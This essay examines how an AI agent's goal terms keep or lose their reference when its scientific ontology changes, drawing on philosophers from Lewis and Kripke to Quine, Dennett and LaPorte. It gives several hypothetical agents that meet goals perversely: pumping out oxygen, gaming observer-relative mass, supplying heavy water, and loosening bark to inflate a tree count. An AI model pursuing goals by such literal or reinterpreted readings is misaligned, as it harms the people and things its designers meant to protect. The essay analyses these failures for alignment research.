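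Philosophers had usually treated bridge laws between an old theory and a new one as extra assumptions, but Lewis pointed out that, with his definitions, they can follow from the new theory. In his example, physiologists posit hormones as whatever substances regulate certain reactions. If biochemists later find that particular compounds fill those roles and that nothing else does, it follows logically that the hormones are those compounds. An agent with good enough new physics could work out what carbon atoms are in the same way, without a programmer's help. This is probably the nearest thing in philosophy to the formula for rebinding that Arbital was missing.

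But the last sentence of *T* is false, because atoms have parts. Nothing fills the role exactly, so under the strict definition "carbon atom" refers to nothing, just like "phlogiston". To avoid this, Lewis allows a term to refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, if it comes near enough. Laudan describes a similar "principle of charity" in Putnam's work, under which Dalton's "atom", Mendel's "gene" and Bohr's "electron" refer to real things despite the errors in the original theories.

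Someone has to decide how closely an atom must fit *T* to count as carbon. If we drop the claim that atoms have no parts, ordinary carbon atoms fit the rest of *T*. But about one carbon atom in ninety is carbon-13, which weighs 0.81 times as much as an ordinary oxygen atom instead of 0.75. Carbon-14 weighs 0.875 times as much. If the agent insists on 0.75, only carbon-12 counts. If it tolerates an error of 10%, carbon-13 also counts but carbon-14 does not.

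Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to settle which assumptions belong to a term's definition, but argues that this normally does no harm. He is right about carbon, since any sensible selection of assumptions from *T* picks out nearly the same atoms. The ambiguity does do harm for a word like "heat" before Black, because what a goal about heat refers to then depends entirely on which assumptions the agent keeps.

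Lewis also left open which version of a theory defines its terms after scientists revise it. If the latest version does, every correction changes the meanings slightly, and two physicists who disagree about the value of a constant mean different things by their words. If the original version does, a historian of physics may know more than a working physicist about what "electron" means. Using the original version looks much safer for an agent's goal, because small changes in meaning could add up without limit if every revision redefined the terms. But the agent would have to keep a copy of its designers' original theory long after it had stopped believing it.

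The harder problem is that several things might fill the role. Lewis says the term then refers to nothing, but he argues that scientists can reasonably hope to avoid this. The philosopher John Winnie had published a proof that no theory picks out its entities uniquely. Lewis accepted the proof but pointed out that it let familiar words change their meaning when applied to unobservable things, which his own account did not allow. For example, the proof let "bigger than" mean one thing for stones and another for atoms.

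A person reading a new theory already understands many words that don't depend on it, such as "weighs" and "has parts". In AIXI-atomic, these words belong to the same model as "carbon", so evidence that overturns one may overturn them all. But if every word in *T* becomes a variable, the memory entries of a computer simulating the right chemistry can fill the roles.

### Whatever these are made of

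In lectures given in 1970 and published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that people can refer to a thing while being wrong about almost everything they believe about it. If an optical illusion had always made gold look yellow, scientists could discover that gold isn't yellow, and they would still be talking about gold. A different metal would not be gold even if it matched the old description. Putnam developed a similar view in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). In these *causal theories*, people introduce a term by pointing to samples, and the term then applies to everything that shares the samples' underlying nature, whatever that turns out to be. Later speakers inherit the reference from earlier ones.

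To use this for rebinding, a designer would give the agent a tray of diamonds instead of a formula. "Diamond" would mean whatever has the same nature as most of the stones in the tray. In 1900, the agent might believe that this nature is a lattice of partless atoms, and thirty years later that it is a lattice of nuclei and electrons. The agent would not have to translate the first belief into the second, because it could study the stones again. This assumes that the agent can still find the stones in its new model, and finding them is difficult in the same way as picking out the right cause of a photograph.

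For unobservable things like phlogiston, which nobody could sample, a causal theory can use effects instead, so that a term refers to whatever produces certain events. But something almost always produces those events, so the term almost never fails to refer. If "phlogiston" means whatever is responsible for burning, it arguably refers to oxygen, although burning uses up oxygen and was supposed to release phlogiston. Suppose an eighteenth-century designer told a machine to prevent fires by removing all the phlogiston from a warehouse. The designer would expect it to remove the charcoal and lamp oil. If the machine reinterpreted "phlogiston" as oxygen, it would pump out the oxygen instead, which would prevent fires but suffocate anyone inside.

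Every stone in the tray is a diamond, but it is also a piece of carbon, a crystal, a mineral and a solid. The stones share a nature at each of these levels, so the agent has to treat them as examples of diamond, not of these other kinds. If it treats them as examples of carbon, it can meet its goal with soot. Philosophers call the difficulty of picking out the right kind the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as".

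More examples narrow the choice. A piece of graphite labelled "not this" rules out carbon, and a quartz crystal with the same label rules out crystals. But examples can exclude only the alternatives the designer has thought of. Natural diamonds all contain about 1% carbon-13, so a tray of them doesn't show whether a stone grown from pure carbon-12 would count. The usual philosophical disputes about water and jade are also about which shared nature matters.

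A designer could add a description such as "the kind of crystal these are", but that brings back the problem of choosing a description, and it may not be enough. In *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, Brigandt (2005) discusses the biological term "homology", the relation between structures inherited from a common ancestor, such as a human arm and a bat's wing. He argues that the causal theory doesn't fully explain what the term refers to, and that adding descriptions doesn't make the explanation satisfactory.

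### Causes of the right sort

If descriptions alone make it too easy for a term to lose its reference, and causes alone make it too hard, the natural step is to combine them. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that only a combination can explain why some theoretical terms refer to nothing. On a mixed account, "phlogiston" would refer to whatever causes burning by leaving the thing that burns. Nothing does that, so the term refers to nothing, and the machine in the warehouse has reason to stop and ask for instructions.

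Whether an old term still refers depends on how much of the old theory goes into the description. Stathis Psillos, in *Scientific Realism* (1999), holds that a term refers to whatever has the core properties that explain its causal role. He takes the core of the aether's role to be carrying light and storing its energy on the way. The electromagnetic field does both, so he concludes that nineteenth-century physicists were referring to the field. Putnam had listed "aether", like "phlogiston", as a term that failed to refer. Both philosophers defend scientific realism, but they disagree about whether a mechanical medium was essential to the idea. A designer who used a mixed account would have to write down the core of each term in the goal before knowing which parts of it were true.

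The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) calls the victories of Psillos and other realists over Laudan "Pyrrhic". He objects that they identify the sound parts of an old theory by checking which parts resemble the current one. This is less of a problem for an agent that has already changed its ontology, since it can compare the two theories, but it is a serious problem for a designer who wants to know beforehand whether a goal will survive such a change.

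Some recent proposals try to avoid relying on hindsight. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, argues that a causal description can stay exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the experimental conditions. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, suggests testing whether we can specify what a physical term refers to using only the range of conditions in which the theory is known to be accurate. The test works best for *effective theories*, which physicists intend to hold only within a certain range, for example at low energies. "Carbon atom" seems to pass, because chemists can specify which atoms they mean by how those atoms behave at the energies of ordinary chemistry, whatever the underlying physics turns out to be.

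Rivat's test has the advantage that a designer could apply it before switching the agent on. But an agent that maximises something may leave the safe range because it is maximising. A diamond maximiser would eventually go to the stars for carbon, and carbon atoms in the core of a star have no bonds.

### Newton's mass

Mixed accounts usually assign a term either one referent or none. In 1973, Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" fits neither case. Kuhn had already used this example. At low speeds, Einstein's equations give almost the same numbers as Newton's, and textbooks treat this as a derivation of Newton's laws. In a passage Norton quotes in *Meaning spaces*, Kuhn calls the derivation "spurious" because it yields a special case of Einstein's laws, not the laws Newton stated.

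Newtonian mass has two properties that come apart in relativity. A body's mass times its velocity gives its momentum, and its mass is the same for every observer. In relativity, *rest mass* (also called proper mass) is the same for every observer but doesn't give the momentum when multiplied by velocity. *Relativistic mass* gives the momentum but depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer:

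relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. For a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the relativistic mass is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 kg. With speed in units of *c*, the body's momentum is 0.75. Newton's formula, mass times velocity, gives this value with the relativistic mass (1.25 × 0.6) but only 0.6 with the rest mass.

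According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concludes that "mass" as Newtonians used it *partially refers* to both quantities and doesn't determinately refer to either. He counts a Newtonian's statement as true if it is true on both readings, and false if it is false on both. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is therefore true. "Mass doesn't depend on speed" is true on one reading and false on the other, so it is neither true nor false.

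Suppose Newtonians build an agent whose goal is to maximise the mass it possesses. The agent has a stone with a rest mass of 1 kg and an external power source.

| Option | Total rest mass | Total relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the stone alone | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Accelerate the stone to 0.6*c* | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |
| Fetch another stone of 0.2 kg | 1.2 kg | 1.2 kg |

Accelerating the stone takes about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly the energy of a five-megaton bomb, and the agent is rewarded for it only if "mass" means relativistic mass. Relativistic mass depends on the observer, so an agent that measures everything from its own point of view has an easier option. It can leave the stone where it is and accelerate itself to 0.6*c*. Every star and stone it left at rest then has 25% more relativistic mass, as measured by the agent.

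The designers couldn't have prevented this by giving more everyday examples, because even at the speed of an airliner the two readings differ by less than one part in a trillion. Most physicists now reserve "mass" for rest mass, but they adopted that convention long after Newton, so it doesn't show what he meant.

Field's account suggests a cautious rule, under which the agent prefers one option to another only if it is better on both readings. Fetching the second stone is better than doing nothing on both readings, so the agent can fetch it. But fetching it is better than accelerating the first stone on only one reading, so the rule doesn't rank those two options. Taking a weighted average of the readings would rank them. If the relativistic reading has weight *w*, accelerating the first stone is worth 1 + 0.25*w*, which exceeds the 1.2 from fetching the second once *w* is above 0.8. But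 if Field is right that there is no fact about which quantity Newtonians meant, *w* can't be the probability that they meant relativistic mass, and the designer has to choose it on other grounds.

Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives a similar example from outside relativity, the meaning of "heavier than" before Newton, when physics didn't distinguish mass from weight. People almost always used the term for things on the Earth's surface, where more mass also means more weight. An agent told to choose the heavier of two stones would do well until it had to compare a 2 kg stone on the Earth with a 10 kg stone on the Moon. The stone on the Moon has five times the mass but weighs slightly less.

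### Priestley's air

Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that philosophers should ask what a word refers to each time someone uses it. His example is the chemist Joseph Priestley, who heated a red compound of mercury in 1774 and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well. Priestley believed that ordinary air stops supporting a flame when it has taken up too much phlogiston, so he concluded that the gas was air without phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air".

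If "dephlogisticated air" means air with the phlogiston removed, it refers to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist. But when Priestley reported that the gas was pleasant to breathe, he was talking about the gas he had made and inhaled, which was oxygen. Kitcher therefore lets the term refer to oxygen in that report and to nothing where Priestley was explaining his theory. "Phlogiston" itself usually referred to nothing, since Priestley and his colleagues meant the substance that burning things supposedly give off. In the 1780s, though, some of them identified phlogiston with "inflammable air", which we call hydrogen. By Kitcher's reasoning, a remark about the phlogiston in a particular flask could then refer to hydrogen.

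In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) defines a term's *reference potential* as the set of ways a community fixes what the term refers to, and applies the idea to genetics. Early geneticists used "gene" for the unit that affects a trait, the unit that mutates and the unit that recombines when chromosomes exchange pieces, and thought these were the same thing. In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer's experiments on viruses showed that the three units are stretches of DNA of different lengths.

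Used as a rule for rebinding, this would let the same word refer to different things in different parts of a goal. Suppose a hospital in 1780 has a machine with two instructions: give patients dephlogisticated air, and make more of it by drawing the phlogiston out of ordinary air. After Lavoisier, the machine should interpret the first instruction as being about oxygen and drop the second. To do this, it would need a record of how the designers picked out what each instruction referred to, which a table of utilities doesn't contain. Even with that record, the uses of a word are hard to separate. If Priestley had said that dephlogisticated air is good to breathe because it contains no phlogiston, he would have been talking about both his gas and his theory.

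Perhaps no single rule for rebinding terms works for every change of theory. *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* argues that different theories in chemistry may require incompatible theories of reference. If so, an agent that always uses the same rule could keep its goal through one scientific revolution and lose it in the next.

### Keeping the equations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* asks whether scientists abandon theories whole or whether some parts are more likely to survive than others. In a paper of 1989, John Worrall answered that the structure survives. His main example comes from Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel derived equations for how much light a transparent material reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration in an elastic aether. Maxwell's theory replaced the aether's vibrations with electric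 and magnetic fields, but the equations stayed the same. For light that hits a surface straight on, they give

fraction reflected = ((*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1))²

where *n* is the material's refractive index, which measures how strongly it bends light. For diamond, *n* is about 2.42 and the fraction is about 17%, whichever theory one believes. *Structural realism* is the view that successful theories tell us about such relations and not about the nature of the things that stand in them.

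Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial continuity between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning, and between the caloric and kinetic theories of heat. For example, phlogiston chemists believed that smelting turns an ore into metal by adding phlogiston, and that rusting removes it again. Modern chemistry keeps this structure of two opposite processes, but oxygen leaves the ore in smelting and combines with the metal in rusting. A smelting machine told to put phlogiston into ore could therefore keep its goal by taking oxygen out. If we only looked for something that "phlogiston" refers to, we would find nothing and discard the goal.

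In that example, "ore", "metal" and "rust" still mean the same things. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 why something has to stay fixed. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's claim, in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), that we know only the structure of the physical world. Take de Blanc's corridor of four squares, where each square except the last has another on its right. The pure structure is that there are four things and a relation that links them in a chain:

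*a* → *b* → *c* → *d*

A spoon, a shoe, a lamp and the Moon can have the same structure as the corridor. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so we can define one that holds only from the spoon to the shoe, from the shoe to the lamp and from the lamp to the Moon. The claim that *some* relation arranges *some* things in this way therefore implies only that there are at least four things. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that the objection was correct.

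An agent that kept only the structure of its goal could attach it to almost anything. Four objects, one of them the Moon, can form a chain in 24 orders, and the Moon is last in six of them. A goal of standing in the last square could therefore become a goal of standing on the Moon. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks in their theorem about unrestricted maps.

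The objection also applies to Ramsey sentences. If only the words for observable things keep their meaning, a theory's Ramsey sentence implies little more than that the theory's observable predictions are correct and that enough things exist. Lewis avoids this problem because the words he keeps fixed include "bigger than" and "part of", even when they apply to atoms. Many structural realists respond similarly by counting only real relations, such as causing or being heavier than, and not arbitrary lists of pairs. But they can't draw that distinction from structure alone, because a list of pairs can have the same structure as a real relation.

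## What makes one higher-level kind, rather than another, the thing referred to?

Newman's objection applies to a theory reduced to its structure. The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that ordinary language has a similar weakness even when none of its words are removed. If they are right, all of an agent's true beliefs about diamonds may not settle what its word "diamond" refers to.

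### Shuffling what the words pick out

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a whole rabbit, there are also attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at the animal and asking "Gavagai?" gets the same answer on all three readings. Asking whether this gavagai is the same one as before would distinguish rabbits from stages, but the linguist first has to translate the speaker's word for "same", and a different translation of that word makes all three readings fit the answers again. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these things "gavagai" refers to, a thesis called the *inscrutability of reference*.

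Quine also had a more general argument, which Reynolds calls Quine's favourite in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*. It pairs each object with a stand-in and reinterprets every word to match. In Putnam's version, the *permutation argument*, the stand-ins come from the same set of objects.

Imagine a world that contains only a diamond, a lump of coal and a cat. The diamond and the coal are on the table. The cat is the heaviest of the three and the diamond is the lightest. Now let the coal stand in for the diamond, the cat for the coal, and the diamond for the cat.

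| Word | Usual reading | Reading after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| "diamond" | the diamond | the coal |
| "is on the table" | the diamond, the coal | the coal, the cat |
| "is heavier than" | cat over coal, cat over diamond, coal over diamond | diamond over cat, diamond over coal, cat over coal |

"Something on the table is heavier than a diamond" is true on the usual reading because of the coal. After the shuffle it is true because of the cat, which now counts as "on the table" and as "heavier than" the coal. "A diamond is heavier than something" is false on both readings. The same holds for every sentence made from these words and logical terms such as "not" and "every". If π is the shuffle, the rule for a word *P* is

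*P* is true of π(*x*) on the new reading exactly when *P* is true of *x* on the old one

The new reading therefore has the same structure as the old one, but with the objects rearranged. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million.

PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam meant the result to refute *metaphysical realism*, which in his sense includes the claim that even an ideal theory of the world might be false. He didn't believe that people's words lack definite referents.

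Putnam rejects the reply that "diamond" refers to whatever causes the agent's experiences of diamonds. He calls this just more theory, because it adds the sentence "Diamonds cause my diamond experiences" to the agent's beliefs, and the shuffle can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. But the shuffle alone doesn't show that reference is indeterminate. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz, 2005) points out that Quine's argument also needs the premise that nothing except the use of language determines what words refer to.

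### Some properties are better candidates

Lewis (1984) replies in *Putnam's Paradox* that a condition on reference differs from a sentence describing that condition. If reference requires a causal connection, diamonds must actually cause diamond experiences. It isn't enough for the sentence "Diamonds cause my diamond experiences" to be true on some interpretation of "cause".

Lewis prefers a condition on the things referred to. Any collection of objects is a possible meaning for a word, but most collections are a jumble. One of his examples is a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few collections have members that really resemble one another. Lewis calls the properties that define them *natural*, and holds that a more natural property is more eligible as a referent. From most to least natural, he ranks being silver,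 being metal, being green and being *grue*. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before 2000, or blue and not examined before then. The correct reading of a language is the one that best balances natural referents against making people's theories true. In the three-object world, the usual reading is correct because being heavier is a real relation, while its replacement holds only because of the shuffle.

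Naturalness also distinguishes objects. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis compares Bruce, a cat, with the cat-shaped chunk of assorted matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly at Bruce's edge but not at the chunk's, so the chunk is a much worse candidate for what "cat" refers to.

The same paper applies this to beliefs and desires, which matters for inferring a goal from an agent's behaviour. For example, an agent guards a sealed box it can never open. On one interpretation, it believes with 90% confidence that the box contains a diamond, and it values a diamond there at 10 and a pebble at 0. On another, it believes with 90% confidence that the box contains a pebble, and it values a pebble there at 10 and a diamond at 0. The expected value is 9 in both cases, so both interpretations predict the same behaviour.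 Lewis shows that one can always swap beliefs and values in this way between possible worlds where the agent's evidence and behaviour are the same.

He therefore thinks we should presume that agents want natural things. If a person tries to stay alive, we say that they want a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. We should accept the simpler interpretation unless we have positive evidence for the stranger one. By the same reasoning, we should presume that a machine that has made a thousand diamonds has the goal of making diamonds, not of making diamonds up to the millionth and graphite after that. This presumption is about how to interpret the machine and doesn't guarantee what the machine will do. If its program contains a switch to graphite, the stranger goal fits it better. The presumption also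 doesn't help us choose between the diamond and the pebble, since both are natural enough.

### Counting from the bottom

Lewis needed a way to measure how natural a property is. He said little about this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* reconstructs his apparent view. Some properties are *perfectly natural*, and for the others,

*F* is more natural than *G* if the simplest definition of *F* from perfectly natural properties is simpler than the simplest definition of *G*

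If "simpler" means shorter, the ranking depends on where the definitions start. Write *E* for "first examined before 2000", and let *bleen* be the reverse of grue, so that bleen things are blue if *E* and green if not. Starting from green and blue,

grue = (*E* and green) or (not *E* and blue)

Starting from grue and bleen,

green = (*E* and grue) or (not *E* and bleen)

Each colour word looks simple in its own vocabulary and complicated in the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", used this symmetry to show that the form of a definition doesn't reveal which words are the odd ones. Lewis breaks the symmetry by taking his basic vocabulary from physics. His candidates for perfectly natural properties are mass, charge and the properties of quarks. Getting from these to cats, pencils and puddles takes long chains of definitions, but he expects the chains for truly miscellaneous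 collections to be far longer.

This ties the word "tree" to fundamental physics. For Lewis, the true physics determines the ranking, so a scientific discovery doesn't change what "tree" refers to. But an agent can calculate the lengths of definitions only from the physics it currently accepts. An agent in 1900 could have defined diamond in a line or two using atoms and bonds. An agent that starts from quarks and electrons would first have to define protons, nuclei and atoms. The ranking stays the same if the definitions of all the rival candidates grow by the same amount, but some may grow more than others.

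A preference for short definitions can also select the wrong thing. Suppose an agent has seen a hundred standing trees and has to work out what they have in common. "A large solid object consisting mostly of cellulose and lignin" fits all hundred, and its definition from physics is far shorter than one that requires a living organism. But it also fits roof beams. Labelling a few beams "not a tree" would correct the mistake, but the agent would have made it because the measure favours short definitions. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers several ways to make Lewis's account more credible. One, which he calls macronaturalism, treats some large-scale properties as natural in their own right, however long their definitions from physics are. The encyclopedia calls it an entirely open question whether the original measure succeeds.

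Even if it does, it wouldn't settle Quine's example. In a footnote to *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis says that attached rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He accepts some moderate indeterminacy of this kind and claims only to have ruled out the wild readings.

### What if there is no bottom?

Definitions can start from the most basic properties only if there are some. Schaffer (2003), in *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, argues that nobody has evidence for a lowest level of parts. He points out that physicists kept finding smaller parts, from atoms down to quarks, and that some have suggested quarks have parts too. He also lists failed predictions that physics was nearly finished. Albert Michelson thought in 1894 that most of the grand principles were firmly established. Max Born predicted in 1928 that physics would be finished in six months.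 In 1979, Stephen Hawking expected theorists to finish before 2000, relying on a theory that physicists have since abandoned.

Physicists also take the alternative seriously. Howard Georgi has suggested that the theories that work at different scales might form an endless series of layers. Schaffer thinks the evidence is neutral and recommends withholding belief.

If there is no bottom level, every complete definition would be infinitely long, and Lewis's measure couldn't rank cats above grue things. Lewis noted that an infinitely complex world might have no minimal set of properties that describes it completely. One possible repair is to stop at some level and compare the lengths of definitions there. Silver consists of atoms with 47 protons, while "metal" covers dozens of elements and needs a longer definition. Both definitions mention protons, so if each has to explain "proton" only once,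 the discovery of quarks adds the same amount to both, and silver's definition remains shorter. This works for kinds that share their lower-level vocabulary. If two kinds depend on different parts of physics, each new level could change which one has the shorter definition.

Schaffer advises withholding belief about whether physics has a fundamental level. That alone is a problem for a designer, who can't wait for the answer and would do better with an account of kinds that works at the level of trees and people.

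### Kinds that a mechanism holds together

Richard Boyd's account starts from the fact that some properties tend to occur together. Oaks have acorns, a certain type of wood and a certain pattern of growth. No single property is essential, so an oak that never produces an acorn is still an oak. Inheritance and the way an oak develops from a seed keep the properties together. Boyd calls such a kind a *homeostatic property cluster*, where "homeostatic" means that some mechanism keeps the cluster stable. An agent using this account would look for a cluster and whatever sustains it. It could then recognise an unusual oak, and finding out what quarks consist of would not change what it counts as an oak.

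The account works less well for trees in general. Many groups of plants evolved into trees independently, so trees don't form a single evolutionary branch. Oaks and pines thicken their trunks with a layer of dividing cells under the bark, which palms don't have. An agent protecting trees would leave out palms if the mechanism is this layer of cells, but would include them if it is competition for light, which favours tall plants. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention always partly determines which mechanisms define kinds, because someone has to decide when two mechanisms count as the same.

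A similar choice arises for persons. An agent that looked for the biological processes that keep a human body working would find human beings, including those in a permanent coma. If it looked for whatever holds together memory, character and plans, it would leave out some human beings and might include things that are not human.

### Kinds that a science needs

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, was arguing against *reductivism*, the view that every science reduces to physics. A law of economics or psychology has the form

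*S*₁*x* → *S*₂*x*

which says that situations of type *S*₁ bring about situations of type *S*₂. To reduce the law to physics, one would need a physical kind that corresponds to *S*₁ and another that corresponds to *S*₂. Fodor doubted that such physical kinds exist in general. As Elffers (2019) explains in *Linguistics as a "special science"*, his example is a monetary exchange, which may involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. These have nothing interesting in common physically, but economists can state laws about them. This is the *multiple realisability* that Pärnpuu listed among the difficult cases for ontology identification. Fodor turns it into an argument for taking higher-level kinds as they are.

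An agent that followed Fodor would ask which groupings appear in the laws of some successful science. Ecologists can make useful generalisations about how trees shade the ground and slow the wind, and these apply to palms as well as oaks. The agent could therefore treat palms and oaks as one kind without finding a mechanism of growth that they share. But a botanist, a forester and a timber merchant group plants differently, so someone would still have to say which science the goal belongs to.

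Millikan raises a deeper objection in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. She argues that if a psychological property can exist in humans, apes, Martians and robots with different inner workings, no single science can cover them all, and each would need its own psychology. Suppose an agent learns from human psychology that persons who lose sleep become irritable. It has no reason to expect the same of a robot that meets the same definition of a person. Even a perfectly clear definition may support very few predictions about the things it covers.

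### Patterns that shorten a description

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every element, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. This test requires neither a mechanism nor an established science. The website Geometry Matters illustrates it with six images of a checkerboard with increasing amounts of noise. Each image takes up 65 KB uncompressed. After compression, they take up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB. The pattern accounts for almost all of the first image and none of the last.

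Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells that Kosoy and Appel also used, shows what this means for a higher-level object. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that changes shape and reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells, listing the state of every cell takes 10,000 bits, while giving the glider's position, direction and current shape takes about 18. To find out where it will be in 200 steps, one can update 10,000 cells 200 times, or move the glider 50 squares along the diagonal. The glider is easy to find and follow, even though the cells that make it up keep changing.

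Trees replace their matter too, more slowly. An agent using Dennett's test would find trees because a few facts about each one (its species, height and position) summarise a great deal of sensor data. Dennett himself was interested in beliefs and desires. Someone who runs onto a platform as the train leaves will probably look at the timetable, and we can predict this from what they want without knowing anything about their neurons. An agent looking for persons would naturally start with things whose behaviour is easier to predict this way than any other.

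The test is easy to pass. The fifth checkerboard compresses by only 11%, but strictly speaking its pattern is still real. Any large data set also contains many patterns. Records of a wood can be compressed by describing trees, planted rows, the seasons or the total carbon, and all of these pass. The philosopher McAllister objected to a related account by asking how we can tell which of the many patterns in data are evidence of real phenomena. Compression also does not guarantee that two minds will settle on the same pattern. Some AI researchers hope *natural latents* will provide that guarantee.

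*Really Real Patterns* (2022) applies the test to the interpretation rather than the data. A physical system really has a pattern if a short program can faithfully read the pattern from the system. This excludes most of Putnam's shuffled readings. With a million objects, specifying an arbitrary shuffle takes about 18.5 million bits, which the usual reading doesn't need. A few regular shuffles, such as "each object stands for its neighbour on the left", have short programs, so excluding them would take a different argument. Unlike Lewis's measure, this one doesn't require a final theory of physics, because the program can start from any level at which we can describe the system, though someone still has to choose that level.

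### Jade and heavy water

Two minerals are called jade. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, and jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Kripke and Putnam held that a word introduced with samples applies to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature. According to Metapsychology's review of Joseph LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Chinese speakers who knew nephrite later encountered jadeite, a similar stone with a different microstructure. After a period of debate, they called it jade too, though on Putnam's view they should have refused.

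Jade can be either of two minerals, nephrite or jadeite, and the accounts of kinds differ on whether an agent that has to collect jade should treat them as one kind or two. By Lewis's measure, each mineral is more natural than the two together, because "nephrite or jadeite" has a longer definition than either. Boyd's account also gives two kinds, since a different chemistry holds each mineral's cluster of properties together. Fodor's approach might support a single kind, because a carver or a dealer could make useful generalisations about both stones. Dennett's test accepts nephrite, jadeite and the combination of the two.

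Sharing a microstructure with the original samples of a gemstone isn't always enough for a stone to get the same name. People first used "topaz" for a yellow stone and extended it to blue stones with basically the same composition. Ruby and sapphire are also the same mineral in different colours, but people don't use "ruby" for the blue stones, which they call sapphires.

Heavy water raises the same question about a more familiar substance, water. Nineteenth-century chemists established that water is H₂O. In 1931, Harold Urey and his colleagues discovered deuterium, a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen. Heavy water, which is made with deuterium, is about 11% denser than ordinary water and freezes at nearly 4°C. Deuterium is hydrogen, so by the formula heavy water is water. But plants given only heavy water stop growing. A greenhouse computer with the goal of giving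 the plants H₂O could follow its instructions exactly and kill them all. Earlier chemists had no reason to say whether "H" covered both forms of hydrogen, because they knew of only one.

LaPorte concludes from cases like these, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, that scientists discover that a sentence such as "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague as earlier speakers used it, not that it was true all along. They then refine the meanings of its words in a way that makes it true. On this view, Chinese speakers made no mistake when they extended "jade" to jadeite, and refusing would not have been a mistake either. LaPorte explicitly rejects the traditional view that scientists discover the essences of kinds.

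A defender of that tradition can reply that people discovered, rather than decided, that jade is two minerals and that whales breathe air and produce milk. Such facts make some ways of refining a word much more useful than others. LaPorte can accept this and still hold that refining the word involves a choice. Longy (2018) criticizes LaPorte more directly in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*. She argues that until the 1860s "jade" had all the features of a word for a natural kind, and that calling it an everyday word with an open meaning, as LaPorte does, doesn't resolve the inconsistencies in existing accounts. To resolve them, she distinguishes scientific kinds from common ones.

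The criticism affects how we should explain the word's history more than what an agent should do. Even with Longy's distinction, an agent told in 1850 to collect jade would still need to know whether its designers meant a scientific kind or a common one. The designers probably never considered that question, and LaPorte seems right that their use of the word didn't settle it.

### How many trees are there in one tree?

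Choosing the kind doesn't settle which particles belong to each member of it. In 1980, Peter Unger pointed out that a cloud has no sharp edge. If we take all the droplets that seem to belong to it and leave out one at the boundary, the rest still look and behave like a cloud, so they qualify as one just as well as the full set does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* describes the resulting dilemma, in which either there are millions of clouds where we see one or there are none. If there are none, it is unclear what "that cloud" refers to, and the same reasoning may apply to human beings.

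Lewis's *Many, but almost one* describes a cat, Tibbles, with 1,000 hairs. The whole cat and the 1,000 versions that each leave out one hair are 1,001 candidates for what "Tibbles" refers to. A tree has the same problem, because it has loose bark, a leaf about to fall and water entering its roots. If 100 particles may or may not belong to the tree, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. Naturalness excludes the chunk of matter that follows the cat Bruce around, but it hardly helps to choose between Bruce and Bruce minus a hair, because such candidates differ by only a few particles and have nearly the same boundary.

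An agent that counted every candidate as a tree could increase its count far more by loosening bark than by planting acorns, because each extra particle of doubtful status doubles the number of candidates. A better rule treats the case as one of vagueness, an approach that Jones (2010) attributes to Lewis in *Too Many Cats*. Each acceptable way of making "tree" precise selects exactly one of the overlapping candidates. "There is one tree here" is then true on every acceptable way of making "tree" precise, while "This flake of bark is part of the tree" is true on some and false on others. This method, called *supervaluation*, resembles Field's treatment of Newtonian mass.

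In *Many Many Problems*, Weatherson (2003) discusses four recent criticisms of this solution. The most important for a designer is Neil McKinnon's argument that nobody can give a plausible theory of which ways of making a word precise are acceptable. Without such a theory, the designer has to list the acceptable ways.

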